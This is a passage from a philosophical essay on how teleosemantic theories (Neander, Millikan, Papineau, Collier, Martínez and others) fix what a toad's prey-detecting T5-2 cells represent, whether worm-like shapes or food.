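In a passage that Egan quotes, Neander distinguishes explaining vision from showing that an animal's behaviour is rational and from explaining why its visual capacity evolved. She writes that the mainstream approach to vision is "primarily concerned with explaining visual processing". This approach breaks perception down into steps, each of which takes in information and passes on a result.

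Ewert's central result shows why Neander thought "food" unhelpful. He found that T5-2 cells distinguish a strip moving lengthwise from the same strip moving sideways. A scientist who described the cells only as food detectors could not state this result, because neither strip is food. The scientist would have to mention length, height and direction of travel.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a more general principle of vision science supports the same conclusion. In standard theories, the visual system represents an object's surface features before it represents the deeper properties that matter for survival. If a toad's vision represented prey only as food, it would represent a deeper property without first representing the surface features that reveal it.

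Neander also appealed to the judgment of neuroethologists, who study the neural basis of natural behaviour. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, quotes her expectation that they will be "finely attuned to what does and does not work". Ewert calls T5-2 cells "prey detectors", which is slightly awkward for this appeal, but Neander did not give neuroethologists the final say. Ewert's usage is also closer to hers than it sounds. He based his category of prey on how toads treated pieces of cardboard, so it can include a cardboard strip, which it could not if "prey" meant something that nourishes toads.

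Neander's argument depends on the claim that the purpose of content is to explain visual processing. Collier thinks that content must also explain why toads behave as they do, and rejects Neander's conclusion partly for this reason. Egan accepts that Neander has won the debate among teleosemanticists over which content to choose, but doubts that explaining the toad requires selected functions or contents at all.

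### Whether a toad can still be wrong

On Neander's view, a toad that snaps at a strip of cardboard sees it correctly. Some early writers thought this absurd. They assumed that a frog's state had to represent a fly or food, because otherwise the frog could never misrepresent anything.

That assumption is mistaken, because the cells can fire when nothing worm-like is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions frogs with damage to the thalamus that try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. In a clearer example, after Ewert damaged a toad's thalamic region, a T5-2 cell fired a powerful burst at a strip moving sideways. On Neander's account, this burst misrepresents the strip as worm-like. On her older account, it would have been correct, because the strip was still small, dark and moving.

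An even simpler error occurs in a case Collier describes, where an experimenter makes a T5-2 cell fire by stimulating it directly with an electrode. The firing represents a worm-like object at a location where there is nothing. Ewert made toads turn towards empty places by applying currents in the tectum, and those turns probably involved errors of this kind.

A more modest complaint is that a healthy toad would hardly ever misrepresent its prey, since all these errors require a surgeon or an electrode. But the capacity to misrepresent does not require frequent errors. If, as Roche and Sober argued, frequent error is not by itself an objection to a reading, rare error should not be one either. Healthy visual systems can also make mistakes of the kind that Neander's theory allows. In a colour contrast illusion, a grey patch can look reddish because of its surroundings, even to a person whose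 eyes and brain are working normally. If the state RED occurs in that person, it misrepresents the patch.

Neander can agree that something goes wrong when a toad swallows cardboard, since the toad has failed to feed itself and its prey-catching has not achieved its purpose. She can still deny that its vision is at fault. Similarly, the haemoglobin of the antelope in the lowland paddock need not be faulty.

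Toads that have learned to treat an experimenter's hand as prey are a harder case, because the hand does bring them food. If their T5-2 cells now fire in response to the hand, Neander's definition implies that the cells misrepresent a large hand as a small worm-like object when they help the toad get food, but correctly represent an inedible strip of cardboard. One could avoid this result by saying that learning has given the cells a new function and so a new content. Neander could also accept the result, since misrepresentation may sometimes be useful if content depends on what the visual system evolved to do.

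### Toads that need potassium

The causal argument assumes that a toad's vision is not sensitive to what makes its prey worth eating. In *Perceiving the World Outside*, Schulte (2018) considers Neander's theory arguably the most sophisticated of those that tie a state's content to its causes, but he does not think it solves the distality problem. His example is imaginary toads that need potassium and so evolved to snap at insects that potassium has turned red.

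The toad's cells fire when an insect has turned red from eating potassium, but not when it has eaten none and stayed another colour. These toads therefore do respond to potassium by way of the insect's colour, much as real toads respond to worms by way of reflected light. Since this response also helped their ancestors survive, potassium satisfies Neander's basic definition. The premise that natural selection cannot favour a sensitivity that an animal lacks does not exclude potassium.

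The added clause makes the result worse for Neander. The toads responded to red as a means of responding to potassium, not vice versa. Potassium therefore corresponds to the worm and redness to the retinal pattern, so the clause implies that the cells represent potassium, not red. As Garson points out, Neander insisted in several places that perceptual states represent the surface properties of objects, not hidden ones, so she would have to change her clause or give up this general claim.

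Food value does not become part of the content of a real toad's state in the same way. The clause selects only among things to which the system already has the function of responding, and food value is not one of them. Responding to food value, in Neander's sense, requires that food value make the cells fire. A worm's nutritional value does not make it long and thin or make it move lengthwise, so it does not make the cells fire. Toads do respond to worm-like things as a means of getting food, but the clause does not favor food on that account, because getting food is different from responding to it.

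Whether a hidden property is a candidate for what the cells represent therefore depends on whether it causes the visible property or only accompanies it. If the insects instead got a red pigment and potassium from the same leaf, and neither substance affected the other, the toads would still catch the same insects and benefit in the same way, and their cells would fire on the same occasions. But potassium would no longer cause the redness, so it would no longer be a candidate.

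Teleosemanticists already accept that content depends on evolutionary history, so they can hardly object to the content of a toad's state depending on an insect's chemistry just because that chemistry lies outside the toad. A more serious difficulty is that, in the changed example, the clause seems to imply that the cells represent insects that have eaten a certain leaf. Eating the leaf causes both the redness and the potassium. The toads benefited from responding to insects that had eaten the leaf, and they did so by responding to red.

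The same reasoning threatens Neander's conclusion about real toads. An earthworm's bodily make-up explains both its shape and movement and why it is good to eat. One could argue that ancestral toads responded to the worm-like configuration as a means of responding to animals with this general build. If so, the content under Neander's clause would be a kind of animal, rather than food or a configuration of visible features. The objection is not conclusive, because toads also eat beetles, woodlice and millipedes, and toad prey may have no single inner nature that explains both how they look and why they are nourishing. But it does mean that Neander cannot dismiss the potassium case just because it is imaginary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Schulte also expects Neander's clause to give the wrong contents in some actual cases, such as smell.

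For Neander, a state carries information about whatever causes it. Food value doesn't cause T5-2 cells to fire, so their firing carries no information about it. If she relaxed the causal requirement and asked only that two things reliably occur together, as Collier's theory does, the firing would carry information about food as well, and food value would again be a candidate for what the toad represents.

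But requiring strict causation also creates problems. Todd Ganson objected in 2021 that we see how far away things are partly by using cues that correlate with distance but are not causally related to it. If he is right, Neander's requirement excludes some ordinary perceptions of distance. E. J. Green argued in 2017 that, on Neander's theory, a state that seems to represent one object moving from here to there really represents that an object is here and then that an object is there. This would directly affect her account of the toad, because the content she assigned to its cells includes movement along the long axis.

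### Three ways to keep redness and exclude potassium

Schulte accepts Neander's basic definition but replaces her clause. He relies on perceptual constancy, the ability to register a stable property of an object while its effect on the senses varies. In his example, quoted by Balthazar, an elongated object one centimetre high covers 2 degrees of a toad's view from far away (about 29 centimetres, by simple geometry) and 32 degrees from very close (less than 2 centimetres). The object makes T5-2 cells fire at both distances. A worm-like object is present every time, but no single retinal pattern is, so the firing represents the object.

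Schulte completes his theory with two further conditions. The first is that the state represents its most natural cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. This rules out saying that the firing represents "this retinal pattern or that one or that one". The second applies when two causes are equally natural, as red and potassium are for the potassium toads. The state then represents the more immediate cause, which in this case is red.

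Balthazar points out that constancy helps Neander's argument only if ancestral toads used it. If worms had always produced the same retinal pattern, the worm and the pattern would have been present together every time, even if toads could cope with variation. This is a small worry, because real toads must have met prey at many distances. Balthazar's main objection, which draws on the chemistry of colour, is that some property of the incoming stimulation may stay the same even when constancy is operating.

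Garson thinks Schulte's naturalness requirement is ad hoc and prefers a proposal that Dretske made in 1986. A kangaroo rat, for example, might detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound and be able to learn new signs, such as a smell. No fixed list of sensory patterns describes what sets off its snake-detecting state, because the rat can always add another. Only the snake stays the same, so the state represents the snake. Garson recommends replacing the clause in Neander's theory with this solution. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replies that Garson's criticisms are mistaken.

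Dretske's proposal suits rats better than toads. Young toads prefer worm-like strips before they have caught any prey, so what their cells represent does not seem to depend on an ability to learn new signs. Schulte's proposal fits the toad more closely, because tectal cells in freely moving toads respond to an object's real size, which is the kind of constancy his proposal requires.

Dretske's proposal also leaves open whether the potassium toads represent redness or potassium, since the insect has both. A defender of Neander can use her own test for which property causes the toad's cells to fire. The cells would fire at an insect painted red even if it contained no potassium, but not at an insect full of potassium that had been bleached. So the insect's redness causes them to fire. The test gives a similar result for real toads, because their cells fire at moving cardboard, which isn't an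 animal.

But the test cannot settle by itself what the cells represent. If an experimenter projected a worm-shaped image directly onto a toad's retina, the cells would fire without a worm, and if a screen hid the worm, they would not fire. The test therefore favours the retinal pattern over the worm when it is applied to links in a causal chain. The defender can use it only to choose among properties of the same object, after another part of the theory has settled which object the state is about.

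None of these repairs follows from the idea of a response function alone. Schulte even prefers the more immediate cause, whereas Neander's clause selects the more distant one. The best reason for Schulte's preference comes from the explanatory argument. A scientist who wanted to know how the imaginary toads recognise prey would vary the colour of the insects and trace the signal back to the eye, and could explain the cells' firing without knowing that the insects contained potassium. For these toads, Neander's explanatory argument supports the content she would want, but her causal definition, as stated, does not.

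## The rival claim that frogs and toads represent food

Neander's causal argument excludes food because food value does not make the toad's cells fire. But this counts against food only if a perceptual state has to represent something that causes it, and Ruth Millikan denies that it does. On her theory, which she set out in a 1984 book and philosophers call biosemantics, the content of a state depends largely on how other parts of the animal use it. The toad uses T5-2 firing to direct its snaps, and snapping benefits it only when there is food to catch. Millikan was still writing about the example in 2024, when her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists an article called "Teleosemantics and the Frogs" in the February issue of *Mind and Language*.

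The information a state carries does not settle whether the state is mistaken, which is one reason to look at how it is used. In *Use and usability*, a review of how several sciences think about representation, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare someone wearing prism glasses, which flip the image entering the eyes, with someone who sees normally. The two people's visual states carry the same amount of information, but the person in the glasses reaches left for things on the right. It is natural to say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are, and we notice the error only because of the reaching. Neander doesn't rely on information alone, since she adds the function of responding to something. Millikan also relies on functions but gives more weight to what happens after the cells fire.

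### Producers, consumers and Normal conditions

Millikan treats a representation as a message that passes from a producer to one or more consumers, which respond to it. Natural selection or learning must have fitted the producer and consumers to work together. They can be separate animals. In one of her examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving often saved these beavers' ancestors when there was danger, but wasted their energy when there was none. The splash therefore means that there is danger at that place and time.

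A splash at another place or time would mean danger at that place and time. Such signals form a family, and a single rule matches each one with a state of the world. Honey bee dances form a richer family, because the length and direction of part of the dance vary with the distance and direction of nectar. The firings of a toad's T5-2 cells also form a family, whose members concern different places.

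Millikan capitalizes "Normal" to distinguish it from "usual". *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) explains that a condition is Normal if it is of the same type as the conditions that helped explain the successes of an animal's ancestors. A Normal condition can therefore be rare.

For the toad, the argument goes as follows:

1. The visual system is the producer, and T5-2 firing is the representation.
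2. The consumer is the group of motor mechanisms that make the toad turn, snap and swallow.
3. Natural selection kept these mechanisms because they fed ancestral toads, so their function is to provide the toad with food.
4. When they did this in the Normal way, there was food at the place where the toad snapped, and this helps explain why the toad got fed.
5. Therefore, T5-2 firing represents that there is food at that place now.

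Philosophers usually give the argument for the frog, and write the result as "frog food here now".

Step 4 needs some defence, because on most of those occasions there was also a worm-like object where the toad snapped. Neander asked which property of a worm makes the cells fire, and we can ask similarly which property makes snapping at it benefit the toad. A toad that snaps at something edible still gets a meal if the object doesn't look like a worm, but it gets none from something worm-like and inedible. So the same sort of test identifies the worm's shape as what makes the cells fire, and its food value as what makes the snap beneficial.

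Size is a partial exception. An edible object too big to swallow does not feed a toad, so "food" here has to mean food that a toad can catch and swallow. The content therefore includes being small, but only because of the size of the toad's mouth.

Millikan's approach also makes the distality problem easier. Neither light reflected from a worm nor a pattern on the retina feeds a toad, so neither is the condition that explains why snapping benefited toads. Neander needed an extra clause to get this result. Millikan's approach also easily handles Schulte's imaginary toads, which snap at red insects because they need potassium. On her account, their cells represent potassium, whether the potassium turned the insects red or merely came from the same leaf as the pigment.

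The claim that the cells represent food also makes it easier to account for toads that have learned to treat an experimenter's hand as prey. The firing is correct if the hand holds food and mistaken if it is empty. That seems more natural than saying that the firing is mistaken even when the toad gets food.

Many philosophers call biosemantics a consumer theory because they think only the consumer's function fixes the content. Millikan rejects this description, and in her later work she gives the producer a larger role. One of her replies below depends on the producer.

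### Papineau's condition for success

David Papineau also explains content in terms of successful behaviour, but his earlier theory started from desires. On that theory, a desire represents the effect that selection favoured it for producing, and a belief is true if acting on it will satisfy the desires it combines with. If you want food and go to the fridge because of a belief, that belief is true when there is food in the fridge. The theory is hard to apply to a toad, which may not have beliefs or desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau once doubted that such simple animals have states with determinate contents.

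Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives an account of representation that also covers simpler animals. When a consumer responds to a representation with some behaviour, the representation stands for the condition that will ensure that the behaviour achieves the consumer's biological purpose. In the toad, the representation would be the T5-2 firing, the behaviour the snap, and the purpose getting food into the toad. The firing would then represent the presence of food where the toad snaps.

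Papineau's own example is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys look up at one call, run into trees at another, and look down at a third. He argues that the first call means there is an eagle because looking up is the right thing to do if there is one. It would still mean this even if the callers regularly gave it in response to fast-moving clouds and low-flying aeroplanes.

Someone might ask why E should be food and not survival or reproduction, which are what ultimately matter to natural selection. If E were reproduction, the firing of a sterile toad's cells could never be correct, however many worms it ate. Papineau avoids this by giving each part of an animal a specific function, which is the most immediate effect the part is supposed to have when we analyse the animal into parts at that level. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, so it has still done its job if the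 lungs fail to put oxygen into that blood. Similarly, a toad's prey-catching system has done its job once the toad has swallowed the food, even if a diseased gut cannot digest it.

Papineau took the idea of a specific function from Neander's 1995 paper, but they reach different answers because Neander applies it to the detector alone, while Papineau applies it to the detector and the mechanism that uses it, taken together. The idea does not determine which part of the animal to apply it to, so much of their dispute depends on that choice.

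Papineau also distinguishes truth from lucky success. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream because it believes there is water there. The stream has dried up, but the monkey comes across a pool on the way. Its belief was false, even though it got a drink. Similarly, if a toad snapped at a strip of cardboard, missed, and happened to catch a fly hidden behind it, the toad would be fed, but the firing would still be mistaken because there was no food at the place it represented.

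### Forty mistakes in a hundred snaps

On this view, a toad could often be wrong and still do well. Suppose a toad meets 100 worm-like objects, of which 60 are edible and 40 are bits of twig and leaf moving in the wind. Its T5-2 cells fire in response to all of them, and it snaps at each one and never misses. Each snap uses 1 unit of energy, and each edible object provides 10 units.

| | 60 edible objects | 40 inedible objects | All 100 |
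|---|---|---|---|
| Energy from food | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Cost of snapping | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Net gain | 540 | −40 | 500 |
| Mistaken firings if the content is "food" | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Mistaken firings if the content is "worm-like" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A toad that never snapped would gain nothing, so selection favours a toad with this detector, and would do so as long as more than 10 of the 100 objects were edible. With 11 edible objects the toad would still have a net gain of 10 units, and on Millikan's account 89 of the detector's 100 firings would be mistaken.

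A toad that could tell the edible objects from the rest would gain 540 units, only 40 more than the cruder toad. Selection would favour the cruder detector if the extra brain tissue used more than 40 units, or if the more selective toad passed up just five of the edible objects and so gained only 495. An animal can therefore do best with a detector that is often wrong.

Papineau discusses the worry that a state cannot have the function of being true if it is usually false. He imagines vervets that call so readily that most of their eagle alarms are false. Calling this readily is still advantageous, because a false alarm wastes only a glance and missing an eagle may be fatal. Selection kept the calls because they help when there really is an eagle, even though the false alarms themselves bring no advantage. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, although most die without doing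 so.

The toad's gains and losses follow much the same pattern. The 40 snaps at inedible objects lose a total of 40 units, so they did not help the toad's ancestors, and the 60 good snaps did. This is a fair answer to the objection that 40 mistakes are too many, but it does not show that the 40 snaps are mistakes. The toad gains 500 units whichever content we give the firing, just as Martínez's peach-eater gained the same total on either description.

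Neander can agree that only the 60 meals explain why the detector spread, and still deny that the toad's vision is at fault when its cells fire in response to a twig. Millikan and Papineau would reply that a system can fail without being broken if a condition its success depends on is missing, as when a sperm has no egg to reach.

### Uninfected food with no crow nearby

Bergman (2021) distinguishes theories that fail to give a state one definite content from theories that give it an implausible one. The main objections to Millikan are that her theory gives states implausible contents.

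For a snap to benefit a toad, the toad needs oxygen and enough gravity to keep it on the ground, as well as food. If every condition of past success became part of the content, T5-2 firing would represent the oxygen level as well as the food. Several philosophers have suggested that Millikan can avoid this by counting only conditions that are specific to the state. Oxygen would then not count, because toads need it whether or not their T5-2 cells are firing.

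Neander raised a harder version of the problem in 1995. A fly might carry a disease, or a crow might be standing close enough to eat the frog. When snapping helped ancestral frogs, the food was not infected and no crow interfered. Millikan's argument therefore seems to imply that the frog's state represents uninfected food with no crow nearby, and the absence of everything else that could have gone wrong. Restricting content to conditions specific to the cells' firing may rule out the part about the crow, since there is usually no crow nearby whether or not the cells are firing. It doesn't rule out the part about infection, because the presence of uninfected food is just as specific to the firing as the presence of food.

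Millikan replies by appealing to the state's producer, the visual system. The state could have such a detailed content only if the visual system had the function of producing states that match that content. To have that function, it would have to be sensitive to something in the incoming stimulation that carried information about infection. The light from a fly carries no information a frog could use to detect infection, so infection is not part of the content.

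Martínez has criticised this reply, and it does seem to threaten "food" as well. Suppose that 3 of the 60 edible objects in the invented example carry a deadly parasite. The light from a worm-like object does not distinguish these 3 from the other 57, but it doesn't distinguish the 60 edible objects from the 40 inedible ones either. If light carries information about food simply because worm-like things are often food, then it also carries information about uninfected food, since 57 of the 100 objects are uninfected food. If carrying information requires more than that, as Neander thinks, the light may not carry information about food either. Millikan needs a notion of information on which the light carries information about food but not about uninfected food.

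Papineau's specific functions offer a better solution. An infected fly is still food, and the prey-catching system has done its job once the fly is in the frog's stomach. If the frog later dies from the infection, or a crow catches it after the meal, the prey-catching system has not failed, just as lung failure is not a failure of the heart.

A frog can snap at a perfectly good fly and miss, so the presence of food does not strictly ensure success, although Papineau's definition requires that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar problem for his theory of belief, since actions based on true beliefs can still fail when background conditions are wrong. He could reply that food ensures success only when the rest of the situation is Normal, but then he would have to say which conditions belong to the background and which to the content.

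### The kimu

In 1992, Paul Pietroski tried to show that Millikan's approach can lead to contents that nobody would accept. He imagined a species of colour-blind creatures called the kimu. A mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill, where they can see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley below at dawn. The climbers escape them, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone.

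Pietroski thinks it is obvious that B represents red and that the kimu climb because they want to see something red. But seeing red never helped a kimu in itself. B helped the kimu by leading them to places without snorf, so Millikan's theory implies that B represents the absence of snorf and that nothing in a kimu's brain represents red.

Pietroski adds that the kimu's behaviour would support his reading, since they would eagerly walk over to a red flag planted in the middle of a crowd of snorf. The kimu may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one standing in front of them.

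Millikan accepts the result. She says B represents something like "fewer snorf this way". In her view, the properties a state represents need not be the ones that cause it. She asks how else a tortoise could think "chow this way", since nutritiousness is invisible and so cannot cause a perceptual state.

On this view, the flag example proves less than Pietroski supposes. It shows that red causes B, which Millikan already grants, and she can say that the kimu who join the snorf have made a fatal mistake. The tortoise example supports her view less, because a critic who thinks that vision represents only how things look will deny that a tortoise's visual state represents chow. Neander could deny this for the same reason she denies that a toad's visual state represents food.

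Carolyn Price defended Millikan's reading in 2001 on different grounds. She thinks the point of attributing contents is to show why an animal's behaviour is appropriate, and that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. Likewise, the presence of food is a better reason for a toad to snap than the presence of something long and thin moving lengthwise.

One reply is that wanting to see red is reason enough to climb a hill, just as people climb hills for the view. This reply works better for the kimu than for toads, because Pietroski stipulated that the kimu enjoy red, whereas there is no sign that toads want worm-like things for their own sake.

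The other reply questions whether content has to make behaviour appropriate. Bergman thinks this is one of three things philosophers have expected of content. The other two are that it gives a standard of correctness and that the state carries information about it. He understands appropriate behaviour broadly, as behaviour that was adaptive for the animal's ancestors in the circumstances the content describes.

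By that broad standard, "worm-like" does reasonably well. In the invented example, snapping at a worm-like object is sensible because it gains the toad 5 units on average. Snapping at food gains 9 units every time, so Price's consideration favours "food" but doesn't rule out "worm-like". However, the firing is a better guide to whether an object is worm-like than to whether it is food, since all 100 objects were worm-like and only 60 were food.

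The kimu are an extreme example. A kimu climbing a hill doesn't seem to be avoiding anything, and its behaviour would look the same if snorf had never existed. A toad that snaps, gulps and wipes its mouth, however, is plainly feeding. One could therefore reject Millikan's view of the kimu and still take her view of toads seriously, although her general theory has to cover both.

### The test of scientific explanation

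Peter Schulte thinks intuitions of this sort are a poor basis for choosing a theory. In *How Frogs See the World* (2012), he proposes an empirical test of whether the contents a theory assigns fit the best scientific explanations of what animals do. He argues that Millikan's theory fails this test for the frog because it includes the property of being frog food in the content, when the content should instead include the properties of being small, dark and moving.

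Neander's explanatory argument is about visual processing, so a defender of Millikan could reply that content is meant to explain behaviour instead. That reply doesn't work against Schulte's test, which requires the theory to explain behaviour.

Neander's point about Ewert's strips then applies to the toad's turning as well as to its cells. If T5-2 firing represents food, we can say the toad takes only the lengthwise strip for food, but we still have to mention shape and movement to explain why.

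Millikan's defenders can also mention the properties that explain when the toad snaps. They already distinguish what causes a state from what it represents, and an explanation of behaviour may need both. When Joan takes a small fox for a cat, we explain her mistake by the animal's size and shape, but we don't conclude that her belief is only about size and shape. So the first half of Schulte's charge holds only if the properties that explain when the toad snaps must be part of what its state represents.

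However, Joan also sees the fox's size and shape, and her belief about a cat rests on visual states with contents of their own. Schulte and Neander object that, for simple animals, Millikan's theory conflicts with the rule that vision represents surface features first. If T5-2 firing represents food, something earlier in the toad's visual system should represent shape.

Papineau's account may supply this. He argues that the edge detectors in our own visual system represent edges because the next stage, which builds up representations of whole objects, treats their output in a way appropriate to edges. Similarly, the toad's T5-1 cells could represent how far an object extends along its path, and its TH3 cells how far it extends across it, because the T5-2 cells use the two signals in ways appropriate to those dimensions. The toad would then represent the features of its prey first and food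 afterwards, as the rule requires.

However, this depends on what we take the T5-2 cells to be for. If their purpose is to fire when there is food, then they succeed when food is present, and the cells that feed into them would seem to represent food as well. To avoid saying that cells closer and closer to the retina represent food, one has to say that the purpose of the T5-2 cells is to combine length and height. But a cell with that purpose seems very much like one that represents a worm-like shape.

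As for the second half of the charge, a scientist can predict which objects a toad will snap at without mentioning food. But food helps explain why the toad's cells are connected to its jaw and tongue rather than to the muscles it uses to run away. Schulte's test favours Neander if explaining behaviour means explaining which objects trigger it. The test counts less against Millikan if the explanation must also cover why the toad tries to eat those objects. In *Frogs recognize prey* (2024), Esteban Withrington has since proposed what the subtitle calls "a causal-behavioral teleosemantics".

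## Five further answers, tested on a distasteful earthworm

The red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*, like cardboard strips and lead pellets, looks like prey to a toad but isn't worth eating. It tastes bad, though it does the toad little harm. Collier writes that Ewert and his co-workers reported in 2001 that this worm makes T5-2 cells fire and that toads try to catch it. The cardboard experiments would lead one to expect this, because the worm is long and thin and moves lengthwise, and nothing in the known circuit between the retina and the T5-2 cells could register its taste.

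Collier assumes that red earthworms are not toad prey. That is reasonable if the toad spits the worm out, but a distasteful worm may still be edible, and a toad that swallowed and digested it would get some nourishment. If we assume for the test that the toad gets none, Neander would count the firing as correct and Millikan would count it as mistaken, just as they do with cardboard.

The worm is a harder test than cardboard for some other answers, because it is a real earthworm and toads eat earthworms. Anyone who thinks the firing represents a kind of animal has to say whether this worm belongs to that kind.

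### Joining the properties together

In "What Do Frogs Really Believe?" (1993), Nicholas Agar argued that the content includes both how the prey looks and what it is good for, so the frog's state represents small, dark, moving food. Since Ewert's toads respond more to shape and contrast than to darkness, the equivalent for a toad would be worm-like moving food.

This is a single content with several parts, and it is correct only if all of them hold. A red earthworm is worm-like and moving but isn't food, so Agar and Millikan agree that the firing is mistaken. They would disagree about a toad that has learned to take food from an experimenter's hand, if its T5-2 cells fire at a hand with food in it. Millikan would call the firing correct, since she requires only that food be present, but Agar would call it mistaken because a hand is not worm-like.

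The proposal is attractive because it puts into the content both the prey's appearance, which makes the cells fire, and its food value, which makes the snap worthwhile. Artiga objects that it removes indeterminacy only by producing contents that nobody would accept. If being nutritious is included because it helped the animal's ancestors, then so are being free of poison and being good for the animal's fitness. A dragonfly, in his example, would have to represent a black, small, nutritious, non-poisoned, fitness-enhancing mosquito. He grants that some people may find this less outlandish than "Today is Tuesday", but says that no scientist attributes contents of this sort.

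The length of the list matters because each added item gives the state another way to be mistaken. In the earlier invented example, a toad's cells fired at 100 worm-like objects, of which 60 were edible and 57 were both edible and parasite-free. So 40 of the firings are mistaken if the content is worm-like food, and 43 are mistaken if it is worm-like, parasite-free food.

Agar could end the list by borrowing Papineau's point that the prey-catching system has done its job once the toad has swallowed some food. That would remove the parasites, but it would also remove the worm-like appearance, since the toad has been fed whatever the food looked like. Neander has a reason to include the appearance and Millikan has one to include the food value, but each reason excludes the other property. Agar needs a reason to include both properties and nothing more, and it is hard to see what that would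 be.

### Two contents for one state

Collier also wants to keep both properties, but as two separate contents. A joined content is mistaken if either property is missing, whereas one of two separate contents can be correct while the other is mistaken. On Collier's view, when a toad's T5-2 cells fire at a red earthworm, they correctly represent something worm-like and incorrectly represent prey.

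To get this result, Collier changes one word in Neander's definition. Where she requires a function of *responding* to something, he requires only a function of *covarying* with it. A state $R$ carries information about a condition $C$, in his sense, if and only if the state makes a difference to the probability of the condition:

$$P(C \mid R) \neq P(C).$$

A barometer needle carries information about a coming storm in this sense, although the storm does not move the needle. A fall in air pressure causes both. Suppose edible prey is in front of a toad at 2% of all moments, but at 60% of the moments when its T5-2 cells fire. The firing raises the probability of such prey thirtyfold, so it carries information about prey, even though the food value of prey never made a cell fire.

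The state must also have the *function* of carrying this information, meaning that natural selection favoured it for doing so. Collier argues that, because carrying more information takes more resources, selection would favour cells whose firing coincides with prey often enough for snapping to benefit the toad, rather than cells that carry as much information as possible.

Collier argues that covarying with prey and covarying with worm-like things are two functions, rather than one function under two descriptions, as with Martínez's peach detector. He imagines a population of toads in which all prey is brown and nothing else is. A toad whose cells responded to brown would catch exactly as much as a normal toad, but if the circuit for detecting brown took more resources to build and maintain, the normal toads would outcompete it. Both sorts of toad benefit from tracking prey, and the normal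 ones benefit further from tracking it by shape. This does separate the two contributions, although the normal toads' advantage comes from their circuit needing fewer resources.

### What the second content is for

Collier wants the second content because he thinks Neander's theory explains only half of what biologists want to explain. He uses a distinction drawn by David Marr, a founder of the computational study of vision. An explanation at Marr's algorithmic level describes the steps by which a system turns its input into its output, while one at his computational level describes the problem those steps solve. "Worm-like" belongs in an algorithmic explanation of the toad, and "prey" belongs in a computational one.

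Collier agrees with Price that a content should show why a behaviour is appropriate, but he sees that this is not enough. Suppose that prey were always within reach and that toads caught it by flicking out their tongues at random. The flicking would always be appropriate, yet nobody would say that anything inside these toads represented prey. Real T5-2 cells, by contrast, have the function of firing when prey is present and not firing when it is absent. Ewert wrote in 2004 that representations of prey are "implicit in structures of shared spatiotemporal features", and Collier reads this as support for a second, implicit content.

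Critics can point to human colour vision. On one hypothesis, our primate ancestors evolved the ability to see red because it helped them find ripe fruit. If so, the cells in our visual cortex that respond to red were selected for covarying with ripe fruit, and it seems to follow that they represent ripe fruit as well as red. Collier admits that this is hard to accept. He replies that T5-2 cells feed into the toad's motor system and serve only prey-catching, whereas the perception of red has few automatic effects on behaviour. The older function of finding fruit may also have lapsed, just as feathers first spread because they kept birds warm but later persisted because they helped them fly. People choosing a mango also rely on its smell and texture.

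This may be true of people in a grocery shop, but the cells of a monkey whose recent ancestors depended on spotting red fruit to survive would still have the second function. Yet it is no easier to accept that the monkey's perception of red represents ripe fruit than that ours does. The definition also doesn't mention how directly a state leads to action. Collier uses directness only as evidence about functions, and he says that a lack of directness would not be enough to rule out a second content.

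Collier has a better answer to an objection about how toads could perceive prey at all. Neander thinks they would have to either infer its presence from the worm-like shape or perceive it directly. Nothing in the toad's brain seems to make such an inference. The psychologist James Gibson held that animals directly perceive opportunities for action (a chair offers sitting, prey offers eating), but most vision scientists no longer hold this view. Collier agrees that there is no inference, since T5-2 cells are the last stage of the toad's visual processing. But he can say that this processing explains how the cells pick out worm-like things, and that worm-like things are a good enough guide to prey for the cells to indicate prey without any inference.

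Collier cannot easily limit the contents to two. T5-2 firing also raises the probability of uninfected food and of something small enough to swallow, and both helped ancestral toads. He can exclude properties that made no difference to selection, such as being brown in an ordinary environment, but being uninfected did make a difference. If he excluded the further contents because biologists have no use for them, what a toad represents would depend partly on what biologists find useful, which a naturalistic theory of content is supposed to avoid.

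The light that reaches the toad's eye poses a similar problem, because the firing covaries with it too. Collier would like to treat light as a mere channel, like the wire that carries information from a petrol tank to its gauge without adding any. He concedes that nobody has yet made this idea precise.

His comparison of the two contents with the two meanings of "some" also works against him, because Neander could accept almost all of it. Someone who says "Some of the guests came" asserts that at least one came and suggests that not all did. If they all came, the statement is true but misleading. By analogy, the firing of a toad's cells at a red earthworm would be true but misleading, because it would strictly represent "worm-like" and suggest "prey".

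### The kind that holds the properties together

Martínez thinks philosophers have gone wrong by trying to choose one property from the list. The properties are on the list because they regularly occurred together, and he asks what kept them together.

Martínez borrows Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds, which says that a kind is a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Peaches are orange, round and nutritious and have a certain sort of DNA, and these properties stay together because peaches grow into trees that bear more peaches. The detector in Martínez's imaginary creature Democritus spread only because orange, round things kept being nutritious.

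The content of a simple detector's state then comes from a recipe:

1. Collect the properties that the detector has the function of indicating, from easily detected ones (orange and round) to useful ones (nutritious).
2. Find the mechanism that has kept these properties together.
3. Take the whole cluster of properties that this mechanism keeps together. That cluster is what the state represents.

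For Democritus the mechanism is probably the reproduction of peaches, and the English name for the cluster is "peach". Starting from either "orange and nutritious" or "round and free of poison" leads to the same mechanism and so to the same cluster. If somebody shows Democritus a cardboard orange, his state is mistaken.

Step 2 needs a restriction, because more than one mechanism may be at work. If the whole Earth were a single self-regulating system, as the Gaia hypothesis has it, that system would keep peaches together with an iron core far below them, and Democritus would have to represent the iron as well. Martínez therefore chooses the most specialised mechanism. Let $K(m)$ be the set of properties that a mechanism $m$ keeps together with the ones collected in step 1. The right mechanism $m^*$ is the one for which

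$$K(m^*) \subseteq K(m) \quad \text{for every such mechanism } m.$$

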